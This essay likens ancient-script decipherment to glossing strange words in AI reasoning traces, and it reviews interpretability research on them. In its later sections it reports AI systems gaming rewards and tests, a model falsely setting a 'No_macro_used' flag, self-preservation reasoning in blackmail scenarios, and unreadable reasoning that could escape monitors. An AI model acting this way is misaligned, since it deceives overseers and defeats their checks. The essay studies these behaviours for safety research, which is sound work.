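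Phonetic readings later confirmed that the frog sign is a verb meaning "be born". At a conference at Palenque in 1973, Linda Schele, Floyd Lounsbury and Peter Mathews combined the two lines of work and reconstructed most of the city's list of rulers in an afternoon. Scholars have since identified most of the signs for syllables. By 2008 they could pronounce about 80% of Maya writing and understand about 60%.

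### Linear Elamite

The recent decipherment of Linear Elamite also began with royal names. Scribes in what is now southern Iran used the script between about 2300 and 1850 BC. A few monuments of King Puzur-Inshushinak have inscriptions in both Linear Elamite and cuneiform, and early twentieth-century scholars used them to find values for a handful of signs. Scholars then made little progress for about a century.

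From 2018 the French archaeologist François Desset published results based on inscribed silver vessels. He looked for the names of rulers already known from cuneiform texts. One sequence of signs ended with the same sign twice, which fit the name Shilhaha, as the double *s* had fit Ramesses. The signs in that name then helped him read others. In 2022 Desset and four colleagues published sound values for nearly the whole script.

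Some specialists have welcomed the decipherment, while others want to see detailed translations before they accept it. Caution is reasonable because many of the vessels come from a private collection and have no record of excavation, so their origin and even their authenticity are open to question. The corpus also has only a few dozen inscriptions. Scholars disagree about whether all the signs stand for sounds, as Desset's team argues, or some stand for words.

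The names probably give good support for the readings of signs that occur in several of them. The readings of other signs depend more on finding Elamite words that fit, which is harder to check. Scholars know Elamite from cuneiform, including Persian royal inscriptions that repeat the same content in three languages, but most of that material is much later than the vessels. Elamite also has no proven related languages that could help with the remaining words.

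### How much each anchor fixes

The table ranks anchors by how much of an unread text each one usually lets a reader decipher by itself.

| Anchor | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | The meaning of a whole passage | Which signs match which words, and how the script works |
| Name | The sounds of the signs in the name | The meanings of ordinary words |
| Picture | The likely subject of a short text | Which word the scribe used, and whether the text describes the picture |
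| Date or number | When something happened or how much there was | What it was, unless the pattern of dates or amounts suggests an answer |
| Related language | Nothing until some signs have values | Which of many possible words is correct |

A full translation comes first because it limits every reading of the passage. Any proposed reading of the Rosetta Stone has to agree with the Greek throughout. But a translation alone can't correct a false belief about the script, and decipherers usually also need names to show where particular signs belong.

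Names give fewer but more precise facts, and they are strongest as evidence when scholars know how the people named were related. Grotefend guessed that the Old Persian inscriptions named kings mentioned by Greek historians. One inscription named a king whose father was also a king, which fitted Xerxes, the son of Darius. Another named a king whose father was not, which fitted Darius himself, since his father Hystaspes never ruled. In 1823, a vase with the name of Xerxes in both cuneiform and hieroglyphs confirmed the reading. But a wrong guess about a name gives wrong values to all its signs. Zender cites the writing specialist Peter Daniels's view that decipherments most often fail because of a badly chosen guess of this kind.

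A picture is less exact because it can suit several words, such as the three Maya words for "dog". A caption attached to one figure is better than a text above a whole scene. Zender describes a Maya vase on which a dog, an opossum and a vulture are dressed as scribes, each with a caption. Read with the sign values that scholars had worked out from other evidence by 1990, the captions end in *ook*, *uch* and *us*, the names of the three animals.

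Dates and numbers rank lower because a reader can learn very little from a single one about the words around it. They are much more useful when there are many of them, and at Piedras Negras they showed more about the subject of the inscriptions than the pictures had. Scholars can also use them without knowing the language.

A related language ranks last as an anchor because it offers a huge number of possible words and no way to choose between them. In 1993, John Justeson and Terrence Kaufman proposed a decipherment of the Isthmian script of Mexico. They had no bilingual text and relied mostly on the reconstructed grammar and vocabulary of the language they thought the script recorded, although they also had dates and a few signs that resemble Maya ones. Critics' main objection is that this evidence left too much freedom in choosing readings.

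Once other anchors have supplied some sounds, however, how much a scholar can understand depends largely on the related language. Knorozov illustrates this with Edgar Allan Poe's story *The Gold-Bug*, whose hero solves an English code by counting letters. The hero would have failed if the hidden text had been *Beowulf*, because Old English is too different from the English he knew. The oldest Egyptian has only one descendant, Coptic, and it is a distant one. The Maya inscriptions are more recent, and their language has about thirty living relatives, so Zender expects scholars to understand it better than they will ever understand the earliest Egyptian.

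## What can anchor the words of a reasoning trace

Champollion worked from one Greek translation and a handful of royal names. Someone reading a reasoning trace usually has far more, including the question, the final answer and often a record of every program the model ran. Any of these could serve as an anchor, because a reader can understand them without first interpreting the unusual words. But most of them show what a passage is about, not what a particular word in it means.

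### The question and the answer

The question a model is answering limits what its trace can be about, much as a picture in a Maya book limited what the text above it could be about. In part of a trace that nostalgebraist published, o3 works on a chemistry problem about cyclohexanone, a ring-shaped molecule, and writes "O-lith at carbonyl doping". The model is discussing the enolate, a reactive form of the molecule that chemists often make with a lithium compound, so "O-lith" probably means lithium attached to the oxygen. "Doping" is harder to explain. The question doesn't help with "Let's vantage illusions parted" or "Let's marinade", because no step in the chemistry corresponds to them.

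Questions are more useful when researchers can change them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. In one version, the model's instructions also contain a line of code that awards points for even numbers. Without that line, Opus always gives an odd number. With it, Opus nearly always gives an even one, such as 42, and never mentions the reward. Comparing the two versions reveals an influence that the model doesn't write about. If an unfamiliar word appeared in a model's traces only when the line was present, the word would probably have something to do with reward. The effect is fragile, though, so researchers would want to see it in more than one prompt.

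The final answer can mislead a reader who assumes that the trace produced it. The small Llama model described earlier calculated a speed of 0.5 metres per second and then chose the correct option, 1.58. If it had used an unknown word for the speed, a reader working backwards from the answer would have wrongly concluded that the word meant 1.58.

### Tool calls and code

Many models can run programs or search files while they work, and each of these tool calls happens at a definite point in the trace. If an unfamiliar verb regularly came just before a model ran its tests, "run the tests" would be a reasonable reading of it. In the GPT-5 specimen, the code after "Now final code steps" would be the obvious place to look for what the model had been "forging".

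Code is reliable evidence of what a model did, except for the names inside it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had to complete a task without macros, which are abbreviations that a program expands into longer code. The model used a macro anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of the script. A reader who relied on the variable's name would have concluded that the model used no macros.

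A model may also ignore what a tool returns. In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied mainly on its own result. So a tool's output shows what the model received, but a reader can't assume that the next sentence of the trace refers to it.

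### Values that a reader can work out

A reader can work out the intermediate steps of some problems without looking at the trace. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) uses fifty such problems, each asking for the capital of the state where a well-known person was born or died. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, a model would normally identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento.

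Suppose a model replaced the names of states with words nobody recognised. According to the answer list, five of the questions have California as an intermediate step, so the word for California should appear in those five traces and rarely in the others. That pattern would be better evidence of the word's meaning than a single match, for the same reason that Knorozov's sign values were more convincing once they worked in several words.

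However, one of the five is a mistake in the list. Margaret Abbott, the first American woman to win an Olympic gold medal, was born in Calcutta. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all but the first five questions, and it made other errors, such as placing the diplomat Ralph Bunche's birth in Georgia instead of Michigan. If a model correctly reasoned that Bunche came from Michigan, a reader who trusted the list would gloss the model's word for Michigan as "Georgia". Like Landa's labels, the list is a useful anchor but has some wrong values, so a reader should check it before using it.

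This method also requires problems with predictable intermediate steps. Mathematical and factual questions often have them, but a model deciding whether to deceive its overseers has no fixed series of intermediate values to work out.

### Earlier checkpoints as parallel texts

If a model's language became strange during training, an earlier checkpoint may be able to solve the same problem in plain English. This is the closest thing reasoning traces have to the Rosetta Stone. But the stone carries three versions of one decree, while the two checkpoints may solve the problem in different ways. Numbers and names that appear in both solutions can help a reader line them up, as the royal names helped Champollion. The reader can then look for the plain word the earlier checkpoint used where the later one has a strange word.

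Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would be easier than comparing the first with the last. If "record" disappeared and "vantage" appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints while the surrounding sentences stayed much the same, "vantage" would very probably be a replacement for "record".

A variation on this method doesn't need matching solutions. Researchers could show an early checkpoint the text that precedes a strange word and see which ordinary words it expects there. For a proposed gloss g and n uses of the strange word, they could calculate

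score(g) = Σ ln P(g | cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the text before use i, and P is the early checkpoint's probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that "vantage" occurs twice. The early checkpoint gives "view" a probability of 0.40 in the first place and 0.01 in the second, and it gives "record" 0.30 and 0.20. "View" scores −5.5 and "record" scores −2.8. "Record" is the better gloss, even though "view" fits the first passage better.

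The score measures what the early checkpoint would have written, and the later model's words may mean something different. The method would also fail on a passage like "vantage illusions parted", where the preceding words are just as obscure. The early checkpoint should come from the same training run, because Sullivan and Koller found that separate runs can drift in different directions.

Early checkpoints are probably least useful for the words that matter most to safety researchers. o3's early checkpoints rarely used "watchers" for anything outside a test's scenario, so their traces contain few plain-English discussions of that subject to compare with later ones. Outsiders also have few early traces to study, because OpenAI has released only a handful from o3 before its safety training. Fang and Marks deliberately worked as if they had lost access to the English-reasoning model they started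 from.

### Translations by another model

Another language model can also supply a parallel text. In 2026 Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, built a translator that turns Claudish into plain English. The "owner-gated" example came from this translator. Deng explains in the university's *Q and A with the Experts* that terms like "load-bearing" and "gated on" come from existing technical fields. Claudish is hard to read because Claude uses these terms so often and packs them so tightly together. Deng has started calling things "byte-identical" too, so people may eventually learn some of this vocabulary without a translator.

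The translator has a good anchor because engineers already use most of these words. But it was made for the text that Claude shows its users, and it would have no comparable anchor for "marinade" in a reasoning trace. Some users avoid the need for translation by telling models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English that the aerospace industry developed for maintenance manuals. That instruction can't explain a trace that a model has already written.

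Models may be able to read text that people can't. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text into a form that was illegible to humans but still usable by other models. But a model told to translate a text into plain English will usually produce plain English even if the text meant nothing. To find out how much of a translation the model made up, researchers need a text whose meaning they already know. Fang and Marks created one and used it to test whether a model's activations could reveal what its unreadable traces meant.

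### The logit lens

After its last layer, a model multiplies a token's activations by a fixed table called the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability of coming next. In 2020 nostalgebraist proposed applying the same table to the activations at an earlier layer. Leaving out a routine rescaling step, the calculation is

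p = softmax(W × h)

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and W is the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so that scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three tokens become about 84%, 11% and 4%. The method is called the logit lens. It gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer, and it requires no extra training.

Fang and Marks tested it on ROT-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. "Capital" becomes "pncvgny", and applying the cipher again restores the original. They first asked several open models to reason in ROT-13, but the models couldn't do it coherently even when asked for the capital of Hawaii. So they collected responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to prompts from real chatbot conversations. They converted the reasoning into ROT-13, left the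 answers in English, and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these examples.

The resulting model answered 72% of the fifty questions correctly, as scored against the imperfect answer list. When Fang and Marks converted its traces back into English and allowed for misspellings, they found the expected person in 73.5% of the traces and the expected state in 83.7%. The encoded traces therefore contained real reasoning, which the researchers could use to check any translation.

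For each encoded word, Fang and Marks measured the probability that the logit lens gave to its English equivalent. On average, this probability was highest in the intermediate-to-late layers and peaked near layer 58 of the model's 80. When the model was about to write "pncvgny", its activations in these layers could still be decoded as "capital", and the last layers presumably turned this into the cipher. Fang and Marks compare the result with earlier findings that multilingual models represent several languages in terms of a dominant one in their intermediate layers.

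They then tried to reconstruct whole traces.

1. Record the model's activations while it writes an encoded trace.
2. Apply the logit lens at layer 58 to every token, keep only the words that score above a threshold, and drop repetitions.
3. Tell a small Llama model that the result is a corrupted transcript, and have it write a readable version.
4. Have a larger Llama model compare this version with the true English text and score the similarity from 0 to 10.

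The reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, where the lens produced mostly noise with an occasional "Roosevelt" or "New York". Averaging the logits from several neighbouring layers made little difference, but the threshold improved the scores significantly. All the questions have the same form, so even unrelated traces resemble one another. To account for this, the researchers also scored traces from two randomly chosen questions.

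Fang and Marks call the method unsupervised, meaning it doesn't use the key to the cipher. But they knew layer 58 was the best because they had compared each layer's output with the true translation. Someone without the key could probably have found a suitable layer by trying several and reading the results, since the difference between layers 40 and 58 is obvious.

### What the reconstruction added

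Most of the invention happened in the third step. The table follows two statements from the question about Sally Ride through the process.

| | Where Ride was born | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| True trace | "I believe she was born in California" | "so the capital is Sacramento" |
| Logit lens | "believe she born somewhere ifornia" | "Sally Ride was born Sacramento answer Sacramento" |
| Reconstruction | "She was born in 1951, somewhere in California" | "Sally Ride was born in Sacramento, California" |

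Ride was born in 1951, but the trace doesn't mention the year, so the small Llama model must have added it from its own knowledge. It also added that she was born in Sacramento, which is false. A reader with only the reconstruction couldn't tell the true addition from the false one, or either from what the first model wrote.

Another question was about the US secretary of state in 2009. The trace names Hillary Clinton, who served under Barack Obama. The reconstruction begins with Condoleezza Rice and George W. Bush and names Clinton later. The small model had some basis for naming Rice, because the logit lens had returned "Cond" several times, including at the start of "Hillary" in the trace. Rice held the office until January 2009, so the first model may have represented her as a possible answer without writing her name. "Cond" could also have been noise. If the first explanation is right,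 the activations held something that a perfect translation of the trace would have missed. The mention of Bush is harder to explain, since the lens had returned "Barack Obama".

Fang and Marks also searched for particular names, which is closer to what Champollion did with cartouches. They recorded the model's activations for a plain English name, such as "Sally Ride", and compared them with the activations throughout an encoded trace. The similarity peaked where the trace mentioned that person. This worked best at around layer 20, much earlier than for the logit lens. However, an investigator has to guess the name first.

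Fang and Marks warn against expecting the same success with language that changed during reinforcement learning. Their model used a cipher of English, and the light fine-tuning that taught it the cipher may have left most of its English representations in place. Drift from reinforcement learning could be more complex, with no English word corresponding to each strange one, and the model's activations might also be less closely tied to English.

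o3's vocabulary presents a further problem, because its strange words are already English. The logit lens might return "vantage" for "vantage", which would tell the reader nothing. It would help only if an earlier layer pointed to a different word, such as "record", before the model settled on "vantage".

### Turning activations into sentences

The logit lens can only return single tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that writes whole sentences about a model's activations. This natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

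L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers measure success as

1 − L / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

which is 0 if the descriptions are no more use than that guess and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Their trained versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good score means the description carries information about the activation, but that information needn't be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Anthropic trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate reconstruction, so the verbalizer could develop its own dialect. To prevent this, the researchers first trained it on summaries written by Claude, then penalised it for moving too far from that starting point. They also tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions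 became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning. The quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

The tool has helped explain some odd language. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an entirely English prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, as though the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies were still in the original language. A similar search might show where a strange word in a trace came from, though a word's origin doesn't settle what it means now.

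The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool wrongly reported a mention of a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about the general theme were more often correct, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The tool might therefore show that "watchers" relates to grading, but it would be less reliable on whether the watcher was a person or a script. Tables of neighbouring words have the same weakness.

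Anthropic's Jacobian lens, another tool from 2026, identifies concepts at intermediate layers by measuring how small changes in one set of activations affect later ones, averaged over many places in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of those places added enough noise to spoil the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into groups and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it was better at finding the intermediate values a model used in its reasoning. They describe this work as preliminary, but if it holds up, a reader could check whether a value such as "California" was present in the activations when the model wrote a word that seemed to stand for it.

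Tools that turn activations into text are becoming more important because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. By December 2026, Anthropic was basing some of its production monitors on these tools, but its interpretability team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For someone trying to gloss a strange word, their output is best treated as suggestions to check against other evidence.

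### Asking the model

A model may give misleading answers when asked what its words mean. Even a fluent informant can do this, as a Maya scribe did when Landa asked him for an alphabet.

Something similar happened in nostalgebraist's test, in which o3 tried to interpret a string of its own odd words, "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim", and ended up repeating them. o3 treated the string as a puzzle with a hidden solution. It turned the number of letters in each word into a letter of the alphabet, which gave "HFIJGHFH", and also tried shifting the words' initials along the alphabet.

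o3 produced a gloss for every word, including "soak" for "marinade", "mirages" for "illusions" and "deny" for "disclaim". It used these glosses only for their initials, which it tried to rearrange into "misnamed". "Deny" fits the phrase "disclaim illusions of oversight", but that gloss could be found in any good dictionary. The loop that followed was the first of several in the same trace.

The question was partly to blame, because giving a model a string of words with no sentence around it and telling it to figure it out encourages it to look for a code. o3 might have done better with a real passage from one of its traces and a choice of plain-English paraphrases.

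Schoen was surprised that o3 behaved as if it had never seen its own vocabulary, but he says this doesn't show whether the words help it reason. He thinks o3 may behave quite differently in its reasoning channel than in its answers to the user.

nostalgebraist replies that in this trace both things happened in the reasoning channel. o3 was analysing the phrase and producing it side by side, and still failed to connect the two. This weakens the argument about channels but leaves Schoen's main objection standing. nostalgebraist isn't fully convinced by the evidence either.

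Models have some ability to report on their own activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and the model could sometimes name it. The researchers could check the model's answer because they had chosen the concept. If o3 offered a definition of "marinade", nobody would have a known answer to check it against.

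## How a proposed reading is tested

For half a century, anyone could publish a translation of the Cretan scripts, and there was little to show whether it was right. Chadwick accepts that guesswork is sometimes correct. But the way someone arrives at a guess gives no reason to believe it, so the guess has to be tested on text they didn't use to make it.

### Failed readings of the Cretan scripts

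In 1931 F. G. Gordon published *Through Basque to Minoan*. He chose Basque on the chance that it was related to Minoan. He decided what object each sign looked like and read the sign as the Basque word for that object. In this way he read several inventories from Knossos as elegiac poems, and his version of the Phaistos Disc includes "the dog emptying with the foot the water-pitchers". He read the lines in whichever direction suited him, and he turned one tablet upside down, so that a drawing of a chariot frame became a vase lying on its side.

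Melian Stawell, whose book came out the same year, thought the language was Greek. She named the pictured objects in Greek, sometimes with words she had made up, and took the start of each name as the sign's sound. One group of signs on the disc became *an-sa-ko-te-re*, and she expanded each syllable into a whole word to get "Arise, Saviour! Listen, Goddess, Rhea!" Many other Greek words begin with those sounds and would have fit just as well. Stawell recognised that the Linear B tablets were inventories but mostly left them alone, although they were the texts where a mistake was most likely to show.

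The Bulgarian linguist Vladimir Georgiev believed the tablets were largely in archaic Greek, mixed with many words from an older language of the region. He read words as Greek where he could and assigned the rest to the older language. He translated one phrase from Knossos as "to the great grandmother-eagle". Scholars now read the phrase as *ka-ra-e-ri-jo me-no*, "in the month of Karaerios", and none of its signs has the value he gave it.

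Ernst Sittig, a German scholar, allowed himself less freedom. In about 1950 he counted the signs in non-Greek Cypriot inscriptions, assumed their language was related to the language of Linear B, and matched signs in the two scripts by frequency and shape. He considered fourteen of his identifications certain, but only three were right. Chadwick thinks the method can work when the language and the spelling rules are beyond doubt. Sittig had assumed the wrong language and had too little text for reliable counts.

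Gordon, Stawell and Georgiev had a more basic problem, which was that they allowed themselves too many choices for any text to count against them. Suppose that a wrong reading has a probability *p* of making sense by accident, and that a method permits *N* independent readings of a passage. The chance of finding at least one that makes sense is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each reading has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding by accident, a method that permits ten readings will produce at least one accidental success about 1% of the time, while a method that permits 5,000 will do so more than 99% of the time.

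Arthur Evans made the opposite mistake when he rejected the Greek word for "foal", *po-lo*, on the Knossos horse tablet. He had some reason for doubt, because a single short word could match by accident. But he could have tried the same Cypriot values on other tablets, and he didn't because he was already certain the language wasn't Greek. Most scholars shared this belief, and in 1940 the eighteen-year-old Ventris wrote that the Greek theory rested on "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility".

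### Four translations of one inscription

In the 1850s many people also thought the decipherers of Assyrian cuneiform were allowing themselves too many choices. Henry Rawlinson, a British officer and diplomat, and Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, maintained that many signs had several possible readings. Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World's Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved* reports one critic's calculation that the eight signs they read as "Nebuchadnezzar" could be read in 393,216 ways, which works out to about five readings per sign.

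William Henry Fox Talbot suggested a test when Rawlinson was about to publish a translation of a long inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I. Talbot pointed out that if other scholars endorsed the translation after it was published, doubters would attribute their agreement to Rawlinson's reputation. So in March 1857 Talbot sent his own translation to the Royal Asiatic Society in a sealed packet. The society asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Julius Oppert to do the same, and a committee opened the packets that May.

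Hincks had received his copy late and finished only 28 of the 54 paragraphs, and Oppert finished 21. Where the judges could compare the versions, they found the general sense very similar. In one passage, all four translations describe the king marching against a people who owed tribute to the god Ashur, although the country's name is spelled Comukha, Qummukh, Kummikhi and Dummukh. Three of the translators also translated a list of 39 countries, and nearly all the names were the same or almost the same.

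The translations also differed clearly in places. Rawlinson had the king hunting wild buffaloes where Hincks correctly had elephants. Rawlinson also had 300 fugitive heretics where Hincks had 300 fugitive female slaves. But the translators had already marked many of the disputed passages as doubtful, which suggests they had a fair idea of what they didn't know.

The translators worked separately, but Talbot and Oppert used sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had published, so the four translations weren't fully independent. H. H. Wilson, one of the judges, recognised that this explained part of the agreement on names. If a published value was wrong, all four could have repeated the error. The trial was therefore better evidence that the rules were definite enough for different people to get the same result than it was that every value was correct.

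It also showed that a word's meaning can be more certain than its sound, and for reasoning traces it is agreement on meaning that matters. Rawlinson called one god Vul, Talbot called him Yem and Oppert called him Ao, but all three described a god who sent storms or floods.

### The tripod tablet

Ventris's early readings of Linear B were also open to doubt. In July 1952 Bennett told Ventris that he disliked the "freedom to supply" consonants that the script omitted. Ventris had worked out his sound values from the available tablets, so he might have shaped them to fit those tablets.

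Carl Blegen, the excavator of Pylos, found a tablet in two pieces on 4 and 10 June 1952. It stayed in a locked box until late July, after Ventris had announced his decipherment, and nobody could read it until conservators cleaned it the following year. In May 1953 Blegen tried Ventris's sound values on it.

| Word on the tablet | Meaning in Greek | Drawing and number beside it |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods | three-legged cauldron, 2 |
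| *ti-ri-po* | tripod | three-legged cauldron, 1 |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared | vessel with four handles, 1 |
| *ti-ri-o-we-e*, *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared | vessel with three handles, 2 and 1 |
| *a-no-we* | earless | vessel with no handles, 1 |

The Greeks called the handles of a pot its ears. Blegen wrote to Ventris, "Is coincidence excluded?"

The match between the handle words and the drawings could, by itself, be a coincidence. Someone who knew that the three words meant "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless", but assigned them at random to the three kinds of vessel, would get all three right one time in six. It is much harder to explain by chance why values fixed a year earlier produced Greek words for these numbers of handles at all, on the same tablet as a word for "tripod" beside a three-legged pot.

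Some of the tablet fits less well. The vessels with handles are called *di-pa*, which has to be Homer's *depas*, although the vowel is unexpected and scholars usually translate *depas* as "cup". In one entry, the word for "larger" is in the form for two objects, but the number is 1. Chadwick explains this as a slip by a scribe who was already thinking of the next entry, which lists two vessels. Georgiev made similar excuses for words that didn't fit, but Chadwick's explanation is more believable because it covers a single word in a list that otherwise matches its numbers, and because the next entry suggests how the slip happened. Chadwick admits that scribal errors in isolated phrases are much harder to detect, and that some had misled him and Ventris.

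The missing end of the horse tablet provided another test in 1955, when Chadwick joined it to the rest. It contained the first word of each line, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which correspond to *hippos* and *onos*, the Greek for "horse" and "ass". Evans had never recorded the fragment, so it couldn't have influenced his reading of *po-lo*.

### Beattie's objections

The tripod tablet convinced Bennett, and Sittig gave up his own theory. Arthur Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh and one of Chadwick's former teachers, remained unconvinced and in 1956 published the first serious attack on the decipherment.

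One of his objections was that readers couldn't tell which words Ventris had used to find the values. If "so many swords" had supplied the values for its own signs, it was no surprise that those signs spelled "so many swords". In reply, Chadwick imagined a coded English message with six words:

| Part of speech | Coded words |
|---|---|
| Nouns | XYZ, ZYX |
| Verbs | XY, ZY |
| Adjectives | XYYZ, YZZ |

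If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, the words are "god", "dog", "go", "do", "good" and "odd". You could start by guessing any one of them, but a wrong guess would turn the others into nonsense. Chadwick then listed eleven Linear B words in which every sign occurs at least twice, and all eleven make sense where they appear.

Beattie also objected to the loose spelling. By his count a single sign might represent as many as seventy syllables, so three signs could in theory give 70³ = 343,000 combinations. Chadwick answered that many of these combinations are impossible. In *pa-ka-na*, for *phasgana* ("swords"), the unwritten *s* can belong to the first syllable or the second, but not both. The result also has to be a real word. That requirement helped a scribe, who knew what the tablet was about, more than it helps a modern scholar with a large Greek dictionary. Because the spelling is loose, words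 beside recognisable drawings are much better evidence than words that merely resemble something in the dictionary.

Many words still made no sense, including *ka-na-to-po* and *ka-na-po-to*. Chadwick replied that most of the words on the tablets are personal or place names, many of them probably not Greek. Unlike the words in Georgiev's second language, many of these names could be identified without any sound values, by their position in lists of single people. He estimated that scholars could identify at least 65% of the complete words as names. *Ka-na-to-po*, for example, is a woman's name.

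Beattie later alleged that Ventris had seen the tripod tablet before he finished the decipherment. Blegen answered that the tablet had been locked away and illegible at the time. According to the Cambridge classicist Thompson (2019), Beattie never accepted the decipherment.

### From ancient texts to reasoning words

The failed and successful decipherments suggest four requirements for a convincing reading, and each can be used to test a proposed reading of an unusual word in a reasoning trace.

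| Requirement | Example | Test for a reasoning word |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Georgiev could assign any misfit to a second language | Write down the gloss and any exceptions before looking at new traces |
| Fresh text | Blegen applied values that Ventris had already worked out | Predict where the word will occur in held-out traces, which played no part in finding the gloss |
| Independent readers | Four scholars translated the Assyrian inscription separately | Have several people or models gloss the word blind, without seeing the proposed gloss or one another's answers |
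| Agreement with outside facts | The drawings showed how many handles each vessel had | Compare the gloss with the task and with what the model does when the gloss replaces the word |

The invented word "ferrymen" can show how the tests work together. The words around it placed it in the same group as "graders" but didn't show whether the ferrymen were people or software. Suppose a researcher thinks the word means "test scripts" and writes this down, with one exception for loops, defined as three or more uses of the word in one sentence. The numbers in this example are also invented.

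To test the reading's predictions, the researcher has the model attempt 300 new programming tasks. The prompt says that a script will check the work in 100 of them, that a person will in another 100, and nothing about checking in the rest. "Ferrymen" occurs in 62 of the script traces, 11 of the human ones and 4 of the rest. If it meant graders of any kind, the first two figures should be similar. The researcher also counts plain-English remarks about being checked and finds them in 70 of the script traces and 66 of the human ones. The model therefore mentions checking almost as often when a person does it, but rarely calls that person a ferryman.

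**Blind agreement.** Two readers each receive the same 50 passages containing the word, without the prompts. They label each use as a script, a person, a user or unclear, and they agree on 41 passages, or 82%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both readers choose "script" most often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

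If each reader uses the four labels for 30, 5, 5 and 10 passages, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.42. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.42) / 0.58, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The readers also receive decoys in which the researcher has replaced an unrelated noun with "ferrymen". If they label most of these as scripts too, they are probably agreeing because they share an assumption about the word. This is more likely when the readers are language models trained on similar text. Two copies of one model would be less independent than Rawlinson and Hincks were.

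To check a reading by replacement, the researcher takes a trace in which the model is deciding whether to cheat by writing code that only works on the tests. They cut the trace just before the decision, replace every earlier "ferrymen", and have the model continue 200 times from each version.

| Words in the trace | Continuations that cheat | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| ferrymen | 60 (30%) | – |
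| test scripts | 56 (28%) | 0.001 |
| human reviewers | 38 (19%) | 0.03 |
| neighbours, chosen at random | 24 (12%) | 0.09 |

The last column shows the KL divergence, which measures how much each replacement changes the results. A gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance with samples of this size, but gaps of 11 and 18 points probably aren't. "Test scripts" preserves the model's behaviour much better than the random word does. The row for "human reviewers" is needed because almost any word connected with grading might beat "neighbours".

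### Why a correct gloss can fail

The replacement test shares some of ablation's weaknesses. A gloss may be correct and still be a phrase the model would never write at that point. *Thought Branches* measured how much this matters by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into traces from scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other traces, and the model itself had written others when it continued from the same point.

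The handwritten and borrowed sentences usually had little effect on the model's decision. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text right around the insertion in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. The model often ignored inserted text or quickly overwrote it. A model might also ignore or overwrite an inserted "test scripts", even if that is what it means by "ferrymen".

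Researchers could instead sample many continuations from just before the strange word and keep those in which the model writes the plain phrase itself. But a model that strongly favors the strange word may rarely do so. *Thought Anchors* warns that its related measure becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten resampled sentences differ in meaning from the original.

A word can also have a clear meaning without affecting the outcome. In the blackmail scenarios, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no influence on the decision, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. If replacing "ferrymen" with a random word doesn't change the results, the experiment can't distinguish a good gloss from a bad one, and the researcher would have to find a passage where the word matters more.

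Replacing one use of "ferrymen" in a long trace might make no measurable difference if the word's influence on the model builds up gradually. *Thought Branches* found that the effect of a misleading hint can build up this way. It gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain answer. The researchers chose traces that didn't mention the hint and copied longer and longer parts of them into prompts without the hint. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence.

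### Fluent translations

A clear English translation by a language model is weak evidence that the reading is correct. The small Llama model's additions about Sally Ride were equally fluent whether they were true or false, and Gordon's poems were also readable.

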